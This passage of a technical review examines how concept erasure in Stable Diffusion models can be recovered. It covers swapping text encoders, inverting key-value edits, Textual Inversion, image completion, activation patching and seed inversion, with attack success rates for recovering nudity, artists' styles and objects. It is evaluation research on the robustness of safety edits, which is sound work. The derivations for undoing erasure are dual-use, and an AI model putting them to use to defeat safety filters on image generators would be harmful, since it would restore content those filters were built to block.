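| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 | – | – |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 | – | – |
| All self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 | – | – |
| All attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 6.8% | 15.5 |
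| All outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 | 0.8% | 16.7 |
| Top 10% outside cross-attention | 81.5 | – | – | – | 0.0% | 15.5 |
| All linear and convolutional | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 | 0.8% | 16.3 |

Xiang and colleagues applied the same erasure objective to different parts of the denoiser. Training only the cross-attention keys and values, the matrices that read the prompt, stopped almost every attack through the prompt, but TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases. When they trained self-attention instead, TINA+ failed completely and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in three of 50 cases. A denoiser edit can therefore suppress the style without changing any of the matrices that read the prompt.

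No set of weights was clearly best. For Van Gogh, training all attention layers worked as well as training all linear and convolutional weights, and Xiang and colleagues prefer the attention layers mainly because training them changes about 89% fewer weights. For nudity, TINA+ recovered more when only the attention layers were trained. Xiang and colleagues suggest that nudity varies more in pose, anatomy and composition than a style does. The three sets that exclude attention or go beyond it differ by at most one recovered case, and the 10% selection has the lowest FID of the three.

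VisualErase also weakens any general claim that U-Net edits can't resist prompt attacks. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, its attack success rate for Van Gogh was 0%, compared with 2% for AdvUnlearn. For nudity, the rates were 0% for VisualErase and 0.7% for AdvUnlearn under the stricter test, but 30.5% and 23.2% under NudeNet. VisualErase sometimes covers a body with a blur, which the stricter test counts as successful erasure but NudeNet may still flag.

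Xiang and colleagues did not train the text encoder with their objective. The caption part of their loss could train an encoder just as the ESD loss can, but the null-prompt part could change only the null embedding. For Taylor Swift, they trained the same attention layers as for Van Gogh and report no results for other sets of weights. AdvUnlearn's experiments cover nudity, styles and objects, so it remains untested whether the encoder or the denoiser is the better component to train for a named person.

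## Exchanging text encoders between models

The text encoder affects the denoiser only through the prompt embedding, so an engineer can move the encoder from one model to another. This swap can test whether an erased concept was blocked in the encoder or in the denoiser, and whether an edited encoder works with denoisers it wasn't trained with.

### Four pairings and a toy model

Let τ and G be the original text encoder and denoiser, and let τ′ and G′ be versions edited to erase Van Gogh's style. Of the four possible pairings, the original, G ∘ τ, draws the style. If both edits work, the other three produce an ordinary painting when the prompt names Van Gogh, so prompting alone doesn't reveal which parts were edited. Restoring the original encoder brings the style back in G ∘ τ′, but not in the two pairings that use G′.

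In a toy model, a prompt embedding has only two numbers. The encoder maps "Van Gogh" to (1, 0) and "painting" to (0, 1), and the denoiser draws swirls whenever the first number exceeds 0.5. The encoder edit maps "Van Gogh" to (0, 1), the same vector as "painting". The denoiser edit leaves the vectors unchanged and raises the threshold for swirls from 0.5 to 2.

| Pairing | Vector for "Van Gogh" | Threshold | Picture | Picture with the original encoder |
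|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ with G | (1, 0) | 0.5 | swirls | swirls |
| τ′ with G | (0, 1) | 0.5 | plain | swirls |
| τ with G′ | (1, 0) | 2 | plain | plain |
| τ′ with G′ | (0, 1) | 2 | plain | plain |

Restoring the original encoder brings the swirls back only in the second row, where the denoiser is unedited. In the last row, it undoes one of the two edits, but the raised threshold still blocks the style.

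### Why the original encoder restores the original model

*TEA* defines a function that helps to explain the second row:

h*(z) = E[φ_c(G(z))]

Here z is a prompt embedding, φ_c equals one if the picture shows the concept c and zero otherwise, and the average is over the starting noise. The function therefore gives the probability that the denoiser generates the concept when it receives z. Encoder-only erasure only changes which embeddings the prompts produce. It doesn't change G, so it doesn't change h*.

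Putting the original encoder back gives every prompt its old embedding again, including the null prompt that guidance uses as a baseline. The result is the original model, G ∘ τ. With the same starting noise and settings, it should generate the same pictures as before the edit, so the swap restores more than the erased style.

No published study appears to have measured this swap, so the claim that it exactly restores the original model's behavior is inferred from how the model is built. The closest measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without AdvUnlearn's encoder. The U-Net is the same in both cases, so going back to the original encoder should raise the attack success rate for nudity from 21.13% to 100% and undo the loss of image quality. A direct measurement would mainly check that nothing else in the model had changed.

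Some edits are even easier to reverse. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes a block inserted between the encoder's layers. The block converts a text embedding into a set of activations, rescales those that belong to the target concept, and converts the result back. It changes the embedding only when it can reconstruct it closely, which is its test for whether the concept is present. Removing the block restores the original encoder, and therefore the original model.

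Restoring the style gives little evidence of where the model stores the look of a Van Gogh, because the original encoder would restore the style whether it sent only a code, like (1, 0) in the toy model, or a detailed description of the brushwork.

### Testing an edited denoiser with another encoder

Swapping in the original text encoder can't undo an edit to the denoiser, because a model with only its denoiser edited already has that encoder. Restoring the model would require the original denoiser. Testing it with a different encoder could still show how broadly the edit applies.

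In the toy model, one engineer might raise the threshold for swirls to 2, while another deletes the rule for swirls. Both denoisers then draw a plain picture for (1, 0). If an encoder from another model maps "Van Gogh" to (3, 0), the denoiser with the raised threshold draws swirls again, while the one without the rule doesn't. This shows that raising the threshold blocked one input that produced the style but left the denoiser able to draw it.

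As a control, the new encoder must produce Van Goghs with the *unedited* denoiser. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the two components don't match. Even with that control, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, if an encoder mapped the name to (1.5, 0), the original denoiser would draw swirls and both edited ones would draw a plain picture, even though one of them could still draw swirls from another input.

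Some evidence suggests that real denoiser edits can resemble the raised threshold. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning brought erased objects back, with high visual fidelity, in models edited with ESD and UCE. This is not conclusive, because the fine-tuning could have taught the models those objects again. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searched for starting noise from which an edited model would regenerate a given picture of an erased concept, and found that the models could reproduce such pictures closely. The paper suggests that some methods had erased the concept "via a text proxy". Neither experiment exchanged encoders, but if that explanation is right, an encoder that produces different vectors for the concept might elicit it where the original encoder fails.

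For one kind of edit, algebra gives the answer. An edit to the cross-attention keys and values can have the same effect as multiplying every text vector by a matrix A. If A has an inverse, an engineer can multiply the encoder's output by that inverse first:

G′ ∘ (A⁻¹ ∘ τ) = G ∘ (A ∘ A⁻¹ ∘ τ) = G ∘ τ

The two matrices cancel, and the edited denoiser generates exactly the original pictures. When the edit redirects a single vector e to e*, the inverse is

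A⁻¹ = I − (e* − e)eᵀ / (eᵀe*)

It exists unless e and e* are at right angles. In the toy model they are, and redirecting (1, 0) to (0, 1) in this way sets the first number to zero for every possible vector, so no encoder could bring the swirls back. Two vectors from a real encoder are unlikely to be at exactly right angles, so changing the text encoder can usually reverse an edit of this form. This too is a deduction, and it doesn't apply to edits in self-attention or the convolutions.

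### Pairing an edited encoder with an edited denoiser

*EraseFlow* (2025), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from the U-Net, reports a test of the fourth pairing, in which both components are edited. The researchers combined its U-Net with AdvUnlearn's text encoder. This pairing suppressed the concept effectively, but its images matched their prompts slightly less well. The researchers then trained the encoder for another ten epochs with AdvUnlearn's loss to reduce the mismatch.

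The loss functions suggest why this can happen. AdvUnlearn's retain term protects an ordinary prompt r only with the *original* U-Net:

ε₀(z_t, τ′(r)) ≈ ε₀(z_t, τ₀(r))

A similar safeguard for a U-Net edit would use the original encoder:

ε′(z_t, τ₀(r)) ≈ ε₀(z_t, τ₀(r))

Neither condition covers ε′(z_t, τ′(r)), the combined model's prediction. An edited text encoder and an edited denoising network can each do little harm when paired with the unedited version of the other, but more harm when used together.

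*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports results for SPEED's U-Net, edited to erase 50 celebrities, combined with HiRM-S's text encoder, edited to erase nudity. The erasure of the celebrities barely changed, with a classifier recognising them in 3.64% of images, compared with 3.46% for SPEED alone. Nudity also remained suppressed, appearing in 0.43% of images from I2P prompts, compared with 0.66% for HiRM-S alone.

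With the edited encoder, the classifier's accuracy on celebrities who should have remained fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal compromise, but a loss of nine percentage points seems fairly large for an encoder edit aimed only at nudity. They give no figure for faces from the edited encoder with an unedited U-Net, so it is unclear whether the encoder harms faces by itself or the two edits interfere with each other.

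### Edited encoders in other Stable Diffusion models

The opposite transfer puts an edited encoder into a model that has had nothing erased. Without further training, Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen. The table shows the results for nudity before and after the exchange.

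| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder | CLIP score, own encoder | CLIP score, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 | 0.311 | 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 | 0.312 | 0.295 |
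| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 | 0.314 | 0.298 |

The encoder works as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in the model it was trained with, and the loss of image quality is about the same. It helps much less in the customised models. The attack still succeeds on more than three in five prompts with DreamShaper, and FID worsens more than in either Stable Diffusion model. Zhang and colleagues describe the encoder as still effective there, which is true only in the sense that it lowers the attack success rate.

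There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. AdvUnlearn searched for adversarial prompts using the predictions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, so it never trained the encoder against prompts that work only with DreamShaper's. Alternatively, DreamShaper may draw nudity more readily when the request is weak or absent. The attack figures alone don't favour either explanation, but an experimenter could separate them by giving both denoisers the same embeddings, including the null embedding, and counting the nude images.

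Lee and colleagues tested HiRM-R's encoder with a U-Net that already had a LoRA, a small set of added weights that changes how a model behaves. This LoRA had been trained to make images more attractive. They used prompts such as "An image of beautiful dog" and compared encoder edits with edited U-Nets that had the same LoRA.

In one set of examples, HiRM-R removed the dog from a park scene and kept the trees behind it. Images of cats and lakes stayed much the same. UCE also removed the dog but changed the cat's pose, and MACE removed both the dog and the cat. A second set of examples, with frogs as the target, gave similar results. Diff-QuickFix's encoder also transferred well.

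These are only example images, with no success rates, and the LoRA is an easy test. It was meant to improve the general appearance of pictures, so it probably changed little about what the denoiser draws for "dog". A harder test would use a LoRA trained on pictures of dogs, perhaps captioned with a new word. The edited encoder might not redirect that word, and the denoiser would have learned more about drawing dogs, which the encoder was supposed to suppress.

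### What a shared embedding space means

Encoders and denoisers can be exchanged only if they use the same "embedding space", meaning that each vector stands for the same thing in both. Vectors of the right length are necessary but not enough. For example, a second toy encoder might send "Van Gogh" to (0, 1) and "painting" to (1, 0). It would distinguish the two prompts as well as the first encoder, but the original denoiser would draw swirls for "painting" and a plain picture for "Van Gogh".

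Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser learned to generate images from the vectors of one fixed CLIP encoder, and closely related models, such as those in these experiments, can keep the same mapping from vectors to images even after further training. AdvUnlearn moves the embedding of a nudity prompt to a region where Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates harmless images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates harmless images there too. The weaker results for DreamShaper and Protogen suggest that customisation can change part of this mapping.

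Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the request for a concept takes much the same form across related models, but it doesn't show where any of them stores the concept's appearance.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the missing artists

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, a version developed by the non-profit LAION. Many users noticed the difference. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* called the new encoder the release's most important new feature.

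Users soon found that artists' names had lost much of their effect. The usual example was "in the style of Greg Rutkowski". Rutkowski, a game artist whose name had been popular in prompts, had publicly objected to the copying of his style. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reported that celebrities and nudity had also become harder to generate.

Some users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this, according to both Artnet News and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He attributed the change to the new encoder: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not." Users would have to add them back by fine-tuning. He said Stability AI did remove explicit images from the training data deliberately, though, because it didn't want an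 open model that could generate both children and pornography.

By Mostaque's account, artists and celebrities faded in Stable Diffusion 2.0 because of the encoder, and nudity because of the denoiser's training images. Users' comparisons of the two versions can't separate these effects, because the release changed both components at once. With subscripts for the versions, users were comparing G₁ ∘ τ₁ with G₂ ∘ τ₂. The mixed pairings, G₁ ∘ τ₂ and G₂ ∘ τ₁, don't separate the effects either, because neither denoiser was trained on the other encoder's vectors.

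The encoder explanation is still plausible. CompVis' model card for version 1 lists LAION as the source of the training images, so the denoiser must have learned Rutkowski's style from LAION's pictures. OpenAI's encoder may have made this easier by already placing his name near similar artwork. An encoder trained on fewer mentions of his name might give it a less distinctive vector, and the denoiser would then have needed more examples to connect the name with the style.

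However, a denoiser can learn to draw things whose look its encoder never learned, as Imagen does with corgis. If enough captioned pictures by Rutkowski had remained in the training data, the new denoiser could in principle have learned his style with any encoder that distinguished his name from others. A filter meant for nudity might also have removed some artwork, even if nobody had chosen artists to remove.

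The next release, version 2.1, gives some reason to doubt that the encoder was the only cause. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the whole version 2 line uses OpenCLIP as its encoder, but also that version 2.1 "brings back many of the old prompts too". It lists the differences from 2.0 as more data, more training and less restrictive filtering. If the encoder stayed the same, those changes to the denoiser's training must have restored the prompts. However, the announcement is promotional, and "many of the old prompts" might not include those with artists' names.

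To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would have to train two denoisers on the same captioned images, one with OpenAI's CLIP and one with OpenCLIP, and prompt both with the same artists' names. They would also have to count how often each name appears in the captions. If a style appeared with only one encoder, the encoder would be the likely cause. But this would show only that the encoder had helped the denoiser learn the style, because the denoiser would still have been trained on the pictures.

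## What the denoiser can draw when the prompt does not name the concept

Besides text, users can steer a denoiser with a fitted vector, an unfinished picture or a specially chosen grid of noise. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *M-ErasureBench* that most research on erasure overlooks such inputs, even though image editing and personalized generation rely on them. These inputs can show what an edited denoiser can still draw after its response to a concept's name has changed. But they also supply information of their own, which is easy to mistake for information stored in the model.

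### Teaching a model a new subject

Personalization methods teach a finished model to draw one particular subject, such as a user's dog or a user's face, from a few pictures. Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), does this without changing either network. It invents a word, S*, and searches for the input vector that makes the model best at removing noise from three to five pictures of the subject:

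v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, τ("a photo of S*"))‖²

Here v is the 768-number vector that the lookup table would give for S*, and ε is the noise added to the pictures.

If the fitted vector produces a good likeness of a private person whose face appeared in neither network's training data, then the model can draw a face it never learned. The denoiser can draw faces in general, and the vector selects one of them. A compressed picture has 16,384 numbers, over 20 times as many as the vector, so much of the detail in the skin, hair and lighting must come from the denoiser.

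DreamBooth, by Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), fine-tunes the denoiser instead. It pairs a rare token with an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog", and trains the denoiser to draw the dog in the user's pictures. A second loss term uses images of dogs generated by the original model, so that "dog" keeps its general meaning. For 30 objects and pets, Ruiz and colleagues measured how closely generated images matched real photographs using DINO, an image-recognition network sensitive to differences between individual dogs. Textual Inversion scored 0.569 and DreamBooth 0.668, while real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 against each other.

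Changing the denoiser closed about half the gap that Textual Inversion had left, possibly because the denoiser's weights can hold details of a subject that no single input vector can specify. But DreamBooth also adjusts hundreds of millions of numbers, while Textual Inversion adjusts 768, so the result doesn't show that the denoiser is a better place for those details than the encoder.

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at the denoiser in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), the paper that introduced Custom Diffusion. They fine-tuned all its weights on a new subject and calculated how far each layer had moved relative to its original size:

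Δ = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ / ‖θ_old‖

When the whole model was fine-tuned, the cross-attention layers changed most, although they have only about 5% of the weights. Custom Diffusion therefore trains just their key and value matrices, along with a vector for a new word, which is enough to teach the model to draw a particular cat. The self-attention and convolutional layers do not change, so the denoiser has to build the new cat from features it could already draw.

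Fine-tuning on a few pictures changes whatever weights reduce the error fastest. Connecting a new word to visual features the model already has may need little more than a change to cross-attention, where the text enters, so fine-tuning results don't show that cross-attention holds the appearance of cats. A painter's style that the model learned from many pictures during its original training could depend on quite different weights.

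Later experience with DreamBooth suggests that the encoder can contribute too. Hugging Face's guide *Training Stable Diffusion with Dreambooth using Diffusers* (2022) recommends fine-tuning the text encoder along with the U-Net and reports better results, especially for faces. The evidence is mostly example images. Training the encoder could help because it makes the request for one face more precise, or because it adds more weights to adjust. One test would be to restore the original encoder after training. If the likeness survived, the denoiser must have learned most of it. Losing the likeness would be ambiguous, because the fine-tuned denoiser might have learned the face but draw it only when given the fine-tuned encoder's vector.

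Personalization is the best available evidence on identities because it works with individual subjects, including people, rather than with roles such as "the president". But the quantitative comparisons by Ruiz et al. and Kumari et al. used objects, pets and scenes, so they provide little evidence about how a model stores a celebrity it already knows.

### Looking for erased concepts without rewriting the prompt

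Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model could still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes less likely to draw the concept even without a prompt. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the difference:

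P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

The probability of picture x given a prompt for concept c, P(x | c), is proportional to P(x) P(c | x). Avoidance changes P(c | x), which links pictures to the prompt, while destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of the concept.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all of which edit the denoiser: UCE, two versions of ESD, RECE, STEREO, gradient ascent and a task-vector method. RECE repeats a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers. Gradient ascent changes the U-Net to increase its error on pictures of the concept, much as few-shot unlearning changes the encoder. The task-vector method fine-tunes the U-Net to draw the concept more often, then moves its weights in the opposite direction.

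The erased concepts were ten objects, including churches and parachutes, and three artists' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. "Completion" means that the original model ran the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column shows the accuracy on other concepts, where higher is better.

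| Method | Plain prompt | Textual Inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
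| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

These are averages, so they don't show which concepts came back most easily. The tests also don't cover nudity or named people.

Textual Inversion recovered the most after UCE, ESD-x and RECE. Lu and colleagues fitted each vector to 100 pictures over 3,000 steps. The method can introduce an unfamiliar object with only five pictures, so a recovered church could be partly new learning. The low score after gradient ascent shows that recovery depends on the state of the denoiser as well as the fitted vector. But gradient ascent also badly damaged other concepts. To test whether it had removed churches in particular, an experimenter could use Textual Inversion to teach the damaged model something entirely new. If that worked and churches still failed, there would be a stronger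 case that gradient ascent had removed churches specifically.

### Finishing a picture

In the completion test, the edited model receives a noisy grid in which a church has already begun to form. Models edited with UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE often finished the church. The unedited model produced a recognisable target 78.0% of the time. The UCE model produced over half as many recognisable targets as the unedited model after five steps, and about 80% as many after ten.

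Some of this success comes from the original model, because early denoising settles much of what a picture will contain and the grid passes that information on. STEREO's score rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model did ten steps instead of five, with STEREO's weights unchanged. But the partial picture can't explain all of the success, because the gradient ascent model received similar grids and almost never finished them.

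A low score is also weak evidence that a denoiser has lost the concept. The prompts in these tests still name the concept, so the model may steer the picture towards something else. HiRM-S scored below 10% in the same test with an intact denoiser, so gradient ascent's 1.1% doesn't prove that its denoiser can no longer draw churches.

Lu and colleagues also cut a square out of the centre of a picture and had each edited model fill the gap. The task-vector model, which had resisted Textual Inversion, produced a recognisable piece of *The Starry Night*. On average, a classifier recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the edited models' pictures, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

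Those percentages greatly overstate what the models remembered. The hole measured 225 × 225 pixels in a picture of 512 × 512, so about 81% of the original remained visible. A classifier could recognise a church from its towers even if the hole contained a grey smudge. CLIP scores computed inside the hole are more useful:

| Model | CLIP score inside the hole |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 |
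| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

Lu and colleagues say that gradient ascent and STEREO produced little or no meaningful content in the hole. But ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent even though it did much worse in the completion test, so these scores don't clearly separate methods that avoid a concept from methods that destroy it.

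### Adding noise and using a classifier

Of these inputs, extra noise helps the denoiser least. Lu and colleagues added more random noise than usual after each step, which let the picture differ more from what the erased model would otherwise produce. They tried 24 combinations of settings for each prompt and kept the picture with the highest CLIP score for the target. In one example, this brought back a church where both Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

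Choosing one picture out of 24 supplies less than five bits of information (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6), which is far too little to describe a church, so the churches' appearance must have come from the model. This is good evidence that a denoiser can still draw at least some of the objects that UCE and ESD were supposed to erase.

The percentages are still hard to interpret. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 24 would succeed about 21% of the time, so a score like UCE's 21.9% could come from attempts that rarely succeed. But targets may also return without unusual amounts of noise. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds noise as it goes, they returned 16.9% of the time after UCE, 20.4% after ESD-x and 13.0% after ESD-u. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they also chose these pictures from several attempts. Either way, an erasure score can depend on the sampler.

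For the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues added classifier guidance. They trained a small classifier to recognise the erased concept in the noisy grids, then nudged the grid at every step to raise the classifier's confidence. They report on their project page that this revealed traces even in models that had resisted other tests. PaperNotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, an unofficial summary, gives success rates of 45.6% for UCE, 47.8% for ESD-x and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise as well raises the rates to 75.6% for UCE and 73.3% for ESD-x. These second-hand figures are only a rough guide.

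The classifier learned from examples of the concept and intervenes at every step, so it could supply much of the missing appearance itself. Recovering a church this way is therefore weaker evidence that the denoiser stores the concept than recovering one in the test with extra noise, even though this method succeeds more often.

Lu and colleagues also examined what a model draws in place of the erased concept. As erasure became stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures. They take a consistent substitute as a sign that the concept was destroyed, though they admit that a model that only avoids the concept can produce one too. For example, HiRM-S edits the encoder to redirect objects to "Elephant", so the model should keep drawing elephants even though its denoiser is intact.

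### The null prompt after an encoder edit

Encoder-only erasure is pure avoidance in this scheme if the model keeps its original null embedding, ∅₀. With an empty prompt, the denoiser receives the same input as before the edit, so the same starting noise and sampler produce the same picture, and the denoiser is no less likely to draw nudity or a Van Gogh.

Image completion and inpainting with ∅₀ would also give the same results as in the unedited model. An encoder-edited model is therefore a useful check on text-free tests, because any apparent loss in its denoiser must be an error.

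Many programs instead run the empty prompt through whichever encoder is installed, so editing the encoder can change the pictures even though the denoiser's weights stay the same. An experimenter who wants to test those weights should save ∅₀ before editing the encoder.

### Putting activations back

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested edited denoisers by adding activations derived from the original model. They compared prompts that differed only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features, to find the features that responded to "cat" in the original model but had become weaker after erasure. They then added those features at their original strength to the edited model's activations and generated pictures of new scenes.

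The table shows how often a detector found the target for three methods that edit the denoiser.

| Concept | Unedited model | ESD-x | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 92% | 56% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% | 15% | – |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% | 78% | 91% |
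| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% | 55% | 3% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 59% | 77% |

Shi and colleagues ran a control that the tests by Lu and colleagues lack. They gave the same strengths to an equal number of other features, chosen at random. In the cases in the table, this brought back the target in at most 6% of pictures. The directions therefore have to be related to cats to recover cats, and just disturbing the model isn't enough.

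Those directions still come from the original model, from which cats had not been erased. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may be building the target from the information it receives. A control with random features can't rule this out, because random features don't describe a cat. The percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, because some pictures contained only textures or parts of the target, and the table reports the better test result from two ways of choosing layers.

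The intervention adds the same direction at every position in the image. That might easily produce an even texture like Seurat's small dots, whereas Van Gogh's curves depend more on where each stroke goes. If so, the contrast between the two painters is better evidence about the intervention than about which style the denoiser still holds.

Failing to recover Monet's style doesn't prove that it was removed, either. The detector recognised the style in fewer than half of the unedited model's pictures, and another direction or strength might have recovered it.

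### Finding the noise behind a picture

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* tests a different kind of input, the starting noise. The researchers took existing pictures of an erased concept and ran the denoising process in reverse to find a seed, the grid of noise from which the edited model would regenerate each picture. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). Only some of the methods, including ESD and AdvUnlearn, were tested on all six.

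To measure the quality of a reconstruction, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and 25 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The edited models generally reached at least 25 dB, which the researchers take as evidence that the concepts survived.

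A seed that could never occur would be of little interest, so they also calculated how likely each seed was under the normal distribution from which the model draws its starting noise. For a seed z_T with 16,384 numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(z_T) = ½‖z_T‖² + 8,192 · log(2π)

They then compared seeds for erased pictures, E, with seeds for ordinary COCO pictures, R:

d = EMD(NLL(E), NLL(N)) / EMD(NLL(R), NLL(N))

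N is ordinary random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. A value of 1 means that seeds for the erased concept are no more unusual than seeds for everyday photographs, and a much higher value would suggest successful erasure. The highest value was only 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many methods scored about the same as the unedited model, and a few values were below 1.

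In the results for nudity after an erasure method called EraseDiff, the two sets of seeds had average NLLs of about 24,400 and 24,900. Random noise averages about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. Both averages are therefore more than ten standard deviations above that of random noise, and a user would practically never draw such a seed by chance. The ratio d shows that erased pictures are about as unusual as ordinary ones, not that either is likely to come up.

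The NLL also depends only on the length of the seed, so two seeds of the same length get the same score even if one looks like pure static and the other contains a faint outline of a church. A seed can therefore score as fairly normal while carrying information about the picture the model is supposed to have remembered.

In a further experiment, the researchers found many different seeds for one picture. With a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh, the reconstructions averaged 24.66 dB and ranged from 19.98 to 26.42 dB. Because one picture can have so many seeds, it is not realistic to erase a concept by blocking them individually. But the search also adjusts the compressed picture before it looks for a seed, so some of the variety may come from the autoencoder, which erasure leaves unchanged.

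Xiang and colleagues reported in 2026 that two tests that use no text, TINA and TINA+, could often recover concepts that denoisers no longer drew when prompted by name. They found that the tests succeeded much less often after some forms of denoiser training.

### Reconstruction without a concept

A denoiser can reconstruct a picture without knowing anything about what it shows. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* writes each denoising step as

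z_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1}/α_t) · z_t − γ_t · ε(z_t, τ(p))

where the α values and γ_t are fixed numbers that depend on the amount of noise at each step. Now imagine a useless denoiser that predicts zero noise for every input. The last term disappears, and each step only makes the grid larger by a fixed factor. Running the process in reverse shrinks the compressed picture z₀ by the same factors:

z_T = √(α_T/α₀) · z₀

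The resulting seed is a very faint copy of the picture. Running the process forwards restores the copy to full strength, so the reconstruction is perfect apart from the autoencoder's small losses. This works equally well for a church, a parachute or an object that nobody has photographed before.

The relative distance d doesn't solve the problem. The seeds for the erased pictures and the COCO pictures would all be faint copies with similarly short lengths. Both sets would be almost equally far from random noise, so d would be close to 1. Together, the PSNR and d would suggest that this denoiser remembered every concept, but its seeds would look abnormal if the experimenter examined their NLLs directly.

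Real denoisers are not this trivial, and the seeds they produce look much more like noise. The example shows only that good reconstruction and a low d aren't sufficient evidence of storage. The actual PSNR results also suggest that scores depend on the kind of picture. Van Gogh's paintings and churches scored lower than nudity and parachutes, which the researchers attribute to brushstrokes and bricks being harder to reproduce than smooth skin or open sky. This difference in texture needn't reflect how much the models remember.

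The main experiments used the pictures' captions as prompts during inversion, so the results don't isolate what the denoiser can do without text.

AdvUnlearn is a useful case because it leaves the original U-Net unchanged, so the U-Net still has whatever it had learned about nudity. Successful reconstruction by inversion is therefore expected, and it gives no reason to think that inversion can distinguish an intact denoiser from one that has lost a concept.

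### Controls with unfamiliar subjects

The best control would be a second denoiser trained the same way but without pictures of churches. If it drew churches just as well from the same unfinished pictures, fitted vectors or seeds, the test would be measuring general drawing ability or information in the input. Only a difference between the two denoisers' results would be evidence of stored knowledge about churches.

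The comparisons so far answer narrower questions:

| Study | Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | the unedited model | poor results caused by the test itself |
| *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* | the unedited model and COCO pictures | difficulties that affect all pictures |
| Shi and colleagues | random features of matching strength | a general effect of disturbing the model |

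None of these comparisons uses a subject that was absent from the denoiser's training data. A control that takes less compute than training a second model would use photographs of an object designed after the model was trained. If the unedited denoiser reconstructed that object as accurately as an edited one reconstructed a church, the PSNR for the church would not show whether the edited model still had the concept.

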